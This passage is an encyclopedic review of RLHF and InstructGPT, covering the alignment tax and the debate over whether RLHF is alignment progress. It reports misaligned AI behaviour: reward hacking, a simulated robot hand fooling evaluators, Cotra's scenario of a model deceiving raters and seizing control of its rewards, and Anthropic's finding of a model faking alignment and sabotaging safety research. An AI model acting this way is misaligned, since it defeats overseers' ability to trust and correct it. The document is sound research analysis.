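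For performance, the description fits the scores with worked examples much better than those without. The scores without examples matter more for InstructGPT, because its main attraction was that customers could ask for what they wanted without giving examples. But few customers asked questions like those in DROP, and labelers strongly preferred InstructGPT on the requests that customers did send. Leike counts this gain in usability as a negative tax.

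In August 2022, OpenAI also reported that some customers found InstructGPT significantly less creative than the pretrained models, a cost the company had not realized from public benchmarks. Open-ended writing was customers' most common request, so this loss was potentially more important than the one on DROP. "Low-tax" was therefore a reasonable description of what OpenAI had measured with worked examples, but too strong as a general claim about the method.

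### Anthropic's results in April 2022

A month after the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic reported an even more favorable result. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* whether alignment training reduces a model's capabilities, and for large models they answered "an almost-categorical no." They compared models of different sizes before and after RLHF on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language.

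Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found "severe" alignment taxes in small models. After reinforcement learning, the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on average when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about the same when it did. The only exception to the large models' gains was TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. The team got these results without mixing pretraining text into reinforcement learning. They warned that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about larger ones.

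OpenAI's figures do not show the same pattern, and size alone did not remove the tax. With worked examples and no pretraining text, the 175-billion-parameter model lost more than the two smaller ones on all four tests in the first table. On SQuADv2, for example, it lost 17.8 points, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model lost 10.8 and the 6-billion-parameter model lost 10.0.

The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. Most of Anthropic's tests were multiple choice, while OpenAI's largest losses were on tests where the model had to write an answer. But both companies used HellaSwag, on which Anthropic's large models improved and OpenAI's PPO model got worse. The training also differed, because Anthropic had no separate stage of supervised fine-tuning on example answers and trained for harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Neither paper tested which of these differences mattered.

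### What alignment costs newer models

Later research on RLHF found performance losses in the same areas where OpenAI had found them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Lin and colleagues in which RLHF reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tested was model merging, which combines the weights of different models, but a slight loss remained.

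The size of the tax also depends on the model. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes an add-on with adjustable strength, trained on a preference reward. Raising the strength from 0 to 2 lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 82.2 to 65.5, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's only from 57.0 to 54.7. Both models improved on TruthfulQA, by 5 and 7 points. This is fairly close to what OpenAI measured in 2022 because it shows how a preference reward affects scores on a test of ability, although the training method is different.

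Most recent work on the tax concerns reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one such model, s1.1-32B, to refuse harmful requests. They used supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, with five passes over the data, and compared two datasets. Examples in SafeChain contain long reasoning before the response, while those in DirectRefusal contain a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. They measured the model's average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions to which it gave a harmful answer.

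| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the model's reasoning score by 7 points and left about half of the harmful answers. On another model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy on a science test by 8 points without reducing harmful answers.

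These figures measure something different from those in the InstructGPT paper. Huang and colleagues trained a finished reasoning model for refusal, without reinforcement learning or human rankings. OpenAI used both to train a pretrained model, mostly for helpfulness. The 31-point loss in Huang's experiment therefore does not mean that the alignment tax from RLHF has grown since 2022.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable with this order of training, but they noticed that SafeChain lowered one model's science test score by only 1 point. That model and the SafeChain data both came from DeepSeek-R1, so the researchers suspected that safety examples do less damage when they resemble the model's own writing. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this by rewriting safety examples to match the style of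 the model being trained. This improved average reasoning accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning by 30.2% for DirectRefusal and 21.2% for another dataset, R1-ACT, while the models remained as safe. Reasoning accuracy fell more when the examples were less like the model's own output, which suggests that much of the tax came from the choice of training data.

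## Whether the method counted as progress on alignment

On 27 January 2022, the day InstructGPT became the default on the API, Fortune reported that OpenAI had announced "significant progress" on the alignment problem. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, described the problem as the difficulty of making sure an AI system does what humans want. Leike told him that InstructGPT had not completely solved it. The model would still sometimes ignore an instruction or say something toxic, and because it followed instructions so well, someone could easily make it more racist or sexist.

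Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told VentureBeat at the launch that "very simple techniques" could make GPT-3 much more aligned, and that safer, more aligned models were doing much better in the market. Connor Leahy, a cofounder of the open research group EleutherAI who had no part in the work, called the performance "impressive" and expected RLHF to become a standard method for many tasks. VentureBeat's reporter was more cautious because some earlier attempts to remove toxicity from language models had fallen short.

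Neither article asked whether the method would work on systems far more capable than GPT-3. Critics pressed that question from June 2022 onward, mostly on LessWrong and related forums. The case for calling InstructGPT progress on alignment depends on four claims:

1. Alignment means getting a model to do what its user intends.
2. InstructGPT was better aligned than GPT-3, and not merely more useful.
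3. RLHF is a building block for aligning stronger systems.
4. Work on deployed systems gives researchers feedback that theory cannot.

### Doing what the user intends

Under the paper's definition, a model that answers a request is better aligned than one that continues it with more requests. But InstructGPT also followed harmful instructions, and it was more toxic than GPT-3 when a prompt asked for toxic text.

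In its August 2022 statement on alignment research, OpenAI admitted that its models did not reliably refuse harmful tasks. It also called deciding "to whom these systems should be aligned" an important challenge, but set it aside as a separate question. This separation is reasonable, since a model that cannot follow instructions cannot follow an instruction to refuse either. But it means that a model can become more dangerous when misused even as it becomes better aligned in the InstructGPT paper's sense.

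Other critics thought that the definition left out the hard part, which is controlling systems whose work people cannot judge. Eliezer Yudkowsky set a very different standard in a list of reasons for pessimism that he posted in June 2022. In *AGI Ruin*, the later edition published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he says he would settle for a powerful system that performs a decisive feat of superhuman engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also argues that many of the problems of such systems will not appear in weaker ones. If so, researchers can learn little about more powerful ones from the good behavior of a model at GPT-3's level.

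OpenAI agreed with part of this. It wrote in August 2022 that aligning its API was much easier than aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Its reasons were that humans could judge most of what customers asked for and that the models were not smarter than humans. That month, OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton made the same distinction between practical alignment, which tries to make deployed models as aligned as possible, and scalable alignment, which looks for methods that still work when people can no longer supervise a model. InstructGPT was practical alignment, and OpenAI did not claim that it had solved scalable alignment.

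### Better aligned or only more useful

OpenAI had described its training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, which sounds more like improving a product than making it safer. Sutskever linked alignment to capability in January 2022, when he told VentureBeat that work on alignment would "only keep increasing the capability, intelligence, and scope" of OpenAI's networks.

In June, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) turned this into a general objection in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They argue that training a model on users' preferences across many tasks can amount to making it more intelligent, "as users prefer smarter models". Their examples include Anthropic's assistant from April 2022. They think greater intelligence has mixed effects on safety, because a more capable model can avoid more mistakes but also do more damage. They therefore ask researchers to measure both safety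 and general ability, and to show that safety improved by more than it would have anyway.

InstructGPT does fairly well on the ability half of this test. Its scores on academic benchmarks mostly stayed near GPT-3's or fell, so greater general ability, as measured by those benchmarks, does not explain why labelers liked it. It does less well on the safety half. It invented fewer details than GPT-3, but it was less toxic only when asked to be respectful, and it was no less biased. It gained most in labelers' overall preference, which is not a measure of safety.

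The idea of unlocking also supports OpenAI's side. If GPT-3 could explain the moon landing to a child but wrote a list of similar requests instead, it failed to use its ability as the user wanted, which is a failure of alignment in the paper's sense. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the paper, applied a similar test in January 2023, when he included work on cases where a model "knows" what people want and does something else among the kinds of research he favored.

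Making GPT-3 more useful and making it better aligned were therefore largely the same change, so people could classify the project as either capabilities or alignment research. Hilton listed InstructGPT as alignment research. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that it seemed "almost fully capabilities research", with some safety lessons, and that people were working on it mainly to improve capabilities. Another commenter thought this was unfair to researchers who cared about safety, whatever the net effect of their work. Habryka accepted that guessing at motives was "iffy", but said they mattered because they would affect what OpenAI did with much more powerful systems.

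### A building block for stronger systems

Most technical criticism in 2022 concerned what would happen if developers kept using human feedback as models became more capable. Yudkowsky's list has two objections. The first is that training a system to score well does not make it pursue the score, or whatever the score stands for, in new situations. His example is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced people who use contraception. The second is that human raters make systematic errors. A system that learned their judgments perfectly would learn the errors too, and could also raise its reward by deceiving the raters or taking control of them.

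In July, Ajeya Cotra (2022) described how this might happen in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She imagines a company that trains a model called Alex on many difficult tasks, using human feedback and other measures of performance. Alex comes to understand that it is a model in training and how its evaluators think. Honest work earns a lot of reward, but because evaluators make mistakes, deceiving them sometimes earns more. Alex's best strategy is therefore to appear safe at all times and deceive people only when doing so increases its reward.

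In Cotra's scenario, copies of Alex are deployed and do research faster than people can follow, and seizing control of their own rewards becomes the better strategy. If the company catches an early attempt and punishes it, Alex may learn to be more patient. Cotra thought an AI takeover more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this kind of training is enough to produce them, and companies take only basic precautions against takeover. She did not predict that all three assumptions would hold. She expected human feedback to deal with everyday problems such as prejudiced speech, so a model could be good enough to sell while the risk of takeover remained.

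In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (30 August 2022), John Wentworth argued that RLHF makes problems harder to notice. He compared it to paying software developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some errors and make the program fail silently on the rest. He also gave a real example, in which a simulated robot hand learned to hover in front of a ball so that it looked to human evaluators as if the hand were grasping the ball. Engineers usually improve a design by seeing what goes wrong, and Wentworth thought that RLHF interferes with this by selecting for mistakes that people overlook.

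A commenter replied that RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, so it could still be decisive in a world where alignment is only moderately hard. Wentworth answered that companies would train away any visible problem without help from alignment researchers. This is a weaker criticism than saying RLHF is harmful. It implies only that the research was redundant, and only if companies would have developed the method just as soon without that research.

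David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, raised the same worry in more mathematical terms in December 2022, in a discussion of Buck Shlegeris (2022), *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*. Dalrymple pointed out that good reasoning and the appearance of good reasoning tend to go together in human writing. A pretrained model reproduces that connection. Dalrymple argued that reinforcement learning breaks it, because the reward depends only on appearance, and that generating many answers and keeping the best would be safer.

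Shlegeris replied that the KL penalty limits this. If training ran until it could improve no further, and without the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed in, the model would give each answer this probability:

$$\pi^*(a\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_0(a\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,a)/\beta}$$

Here *π*₀ is the supervised model, *r* the reward, *β* the strength of the penalty, and *Z* a constant that makes the probabilities add to 1. Training would therefore only reweight answers the supervised model could already give, as picking the best of many answers also does. Shlegeris saw no general reason to expect reinforcement learning to be worse.

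How reassuring this is depends on *β*. At InstructGPT's value of 0.02, full optimization multiplies an answer's likelihood relative to another by *e*⁵, or about 148, if it scores just 0.1 higher. Yet under the reward model, a labeler would prefer the higher-scoring answer only 52% of the time. OpenAI's training stopped well short of full optimization, but a small bias in the reward could strongly affect a model trained to that limit. Dalrymple acknowledged that he had missed this penalty when he read the InstructGPT paper. He felt "slightly better about RLHF now, but not much".

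OpenAI had already said in an August 2022 statement by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu that it did not expect RLHF to be enough to align AGI. The method depends on people accurately judging a model's work, but more capable models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear. OpenAI called RLHF a "core building block" for other proposals and planned to train models that help people evaluate other models. In one test, critical comments written by a model helped people find 50% more flaws in summaries. Another model wrote chapter summaries so that evaluators could judge the summary of a book they had not read.

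OpenAI wanted AI systems to eventually do most alignment research, with humans reviewing the results. It listed serious ways this could fail: an assistant's biases could distort the evaluation, the hardest parts of alignment might have nothing to do with the training signal, and any model capable enough to help might already be too dangerous to use. One critic complained that OpenAI kept writing "we believe" without explaining why. The complaint was fair, particularly for the central assumption that evaluating alignment research is much easier than doing it.

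In his post, Shlegeris separated the questions people were arguing about. He considered RLHF with unaided human evaluators a baseline that was likely to go badly if a developer relied on it to align AGI. But he expected good plans to include some form of training on evaluators' judgments, just as they would include backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights, and he would not call either one an alignment plan. Dalrymple thought few people disputed Shlegeris's views on the baseline or on the role of such training. He thought the contested question was whether research that builds on RLHF is promising, and he noted that Shlegeris had said yes without directly arguing for it.

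### Learning from deployment, and its price

OpenAI also argued in August 2022 that its API showed how well alignment techniques worked on a wide range of tasks that people would pay for. It had heard customers' complaints about InstructGPT's creativity through the API. In January 2023, Christiano made the broader argument that researchers could hardly persuade others to work on the ways RLHF might fail before anyone had built it and seen those failures. More ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also needed the same machinery for learning from expensive human judgments.

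This feedback is valuable for problems that show up early, but it cannot reveal those that appear only when a model is powerful enough to act on them, which are the kind that worried Yudkowsky and Cotra. Deployment also had a downside. Hilton wrote in August 2022 that GPT-3 and the API had drawn much more attention to large language models and created "somewhat of a competitive spirit" around them. He did not think OpenAI had predicted this.

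The objection became more urgent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If RLHF made language models profitable, it might have sped up the development of dangerous systems and left less time for safety research. In December, Shlegeris thought a notable speedup was quite plausible and probably bad, although he was less sure it was bad than most LessWrong commenters were.

### Christiano and Habryka on ChatGPT

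In January 2023, Christiano defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 against the charge. He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", since imitating good examples worked nearly as well. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had made powerful AI arrive perhaps a few days sooner. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would only postpone progress, because people would underestimate what models could do and then catch up more abruptly when they found out.

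Habryka was baffled that anyone could write this so soon after ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and he credited it with most of ChatGPT's success. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value.

Christiano disagreed about the cause, pointing out that ChatGPT talked directly with ordinary users, that anyone could easily try it, and that most people had not noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He expected that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Habryka doubted this because RLHF gave developers finer control, especially over the offensive statements that had caused earlier chatbots to fail. Habryka thought this was probably their main point of disagreement.

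Christiano was right that RLHF was not the only difference, because the underlying model had also improved. He also compared the supervised text-davinci-002 with the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003 and judged the difference real but modest. However, performance on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people try to provoke it.

Bing's chatbot, known as Sydney, provided an inconclusive version of such a test in February 2023, because its training method was unconfirmed. After it behaved badly in public, Habryka took this as evidence that supervised training could not produce a viable product, relying on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Another participant replied that Microsoft had trained it poorly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that even text-davinci-002 did not.

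Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure unreasonable. He asked how much total investment Habryka had in mind for 2023, and Habryka said $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending inside large companies. That would make ChatGPT's share 2 to 5%, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. They still disagreed about how much sooner AGI would arrive because of the release. Christiano estimated one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 because he expected the extra money to go more directly toward AGI and was worried about a race.

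These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF, which implies at least four to eight weeks on his estimate. Christiano's figure for RLHF alone would be much lower, since he thought ChatGPT would have succeeded without it and that others would have developed the method anyway. Neither could test these numbers, which depend on what other companies would have done.

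Christiano had expected more advanced methods, such as debate, to start working on models about the size of Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. He therefore accepted one argument against his early work, that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else.

He also urged people to ask whether a project addressed an important failure, such as a model giving wrong answers that evaluators cannot detect, rather than count every improvement in RLHF as an improvement in alignment because of a "vague association" between the two. By that standard, the original work could be worthwhile as a first step, but much of the later work to improve chatbots was not alignment research.

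### What later evidence adds

Later evidence is most relevant to the objection that RLHF rewards whatever looks good to evaluators. The objection is consistent with 2024 experiments in which approval rose while correctness barely changed, and with the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025. The GPT-4o case also supports OpenAI's argument for deployment, because public use revealed a problem the company had missed. But sycophancy is easy to notice once many people use a model, and Wentworth was concerned about failures that stay hidden.

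An Anthropic experiment comes closer to that concern. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to do things nobody had rewarded, including pretending to be aligned, cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage safety research.

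The researchers then applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts. The model behaved well on tests that resembled those chats but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, in which it acted with some independence. A developer who ran only the chat tests would have thought the problem was solved, much as Wentworth had warned. More varied RLHF prompts did help, which supports the commenter who told Wentworth that the method both fixes and hides problems. Preventing the cheating also helped, as did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which stopped the cheating from spreading into other bad behavior. The researchers had helped the model by describing the cheats to it, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

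No comparable evidence exists on whether RLHF sped up AI by days or by months. The Anthropic experiment does bear on how likely models were to become deceptive despite simple countermeasures, a question Christiano called "completely open" in January 2023. He thought the existing arguments made such deception plausible but could not justify 90% confidence instead of 50%. Anthropic's model pretended to be aligned, and RLHF on ordinary chats did not fully eliminate its misbehavior, but other fairly simple measures helped.
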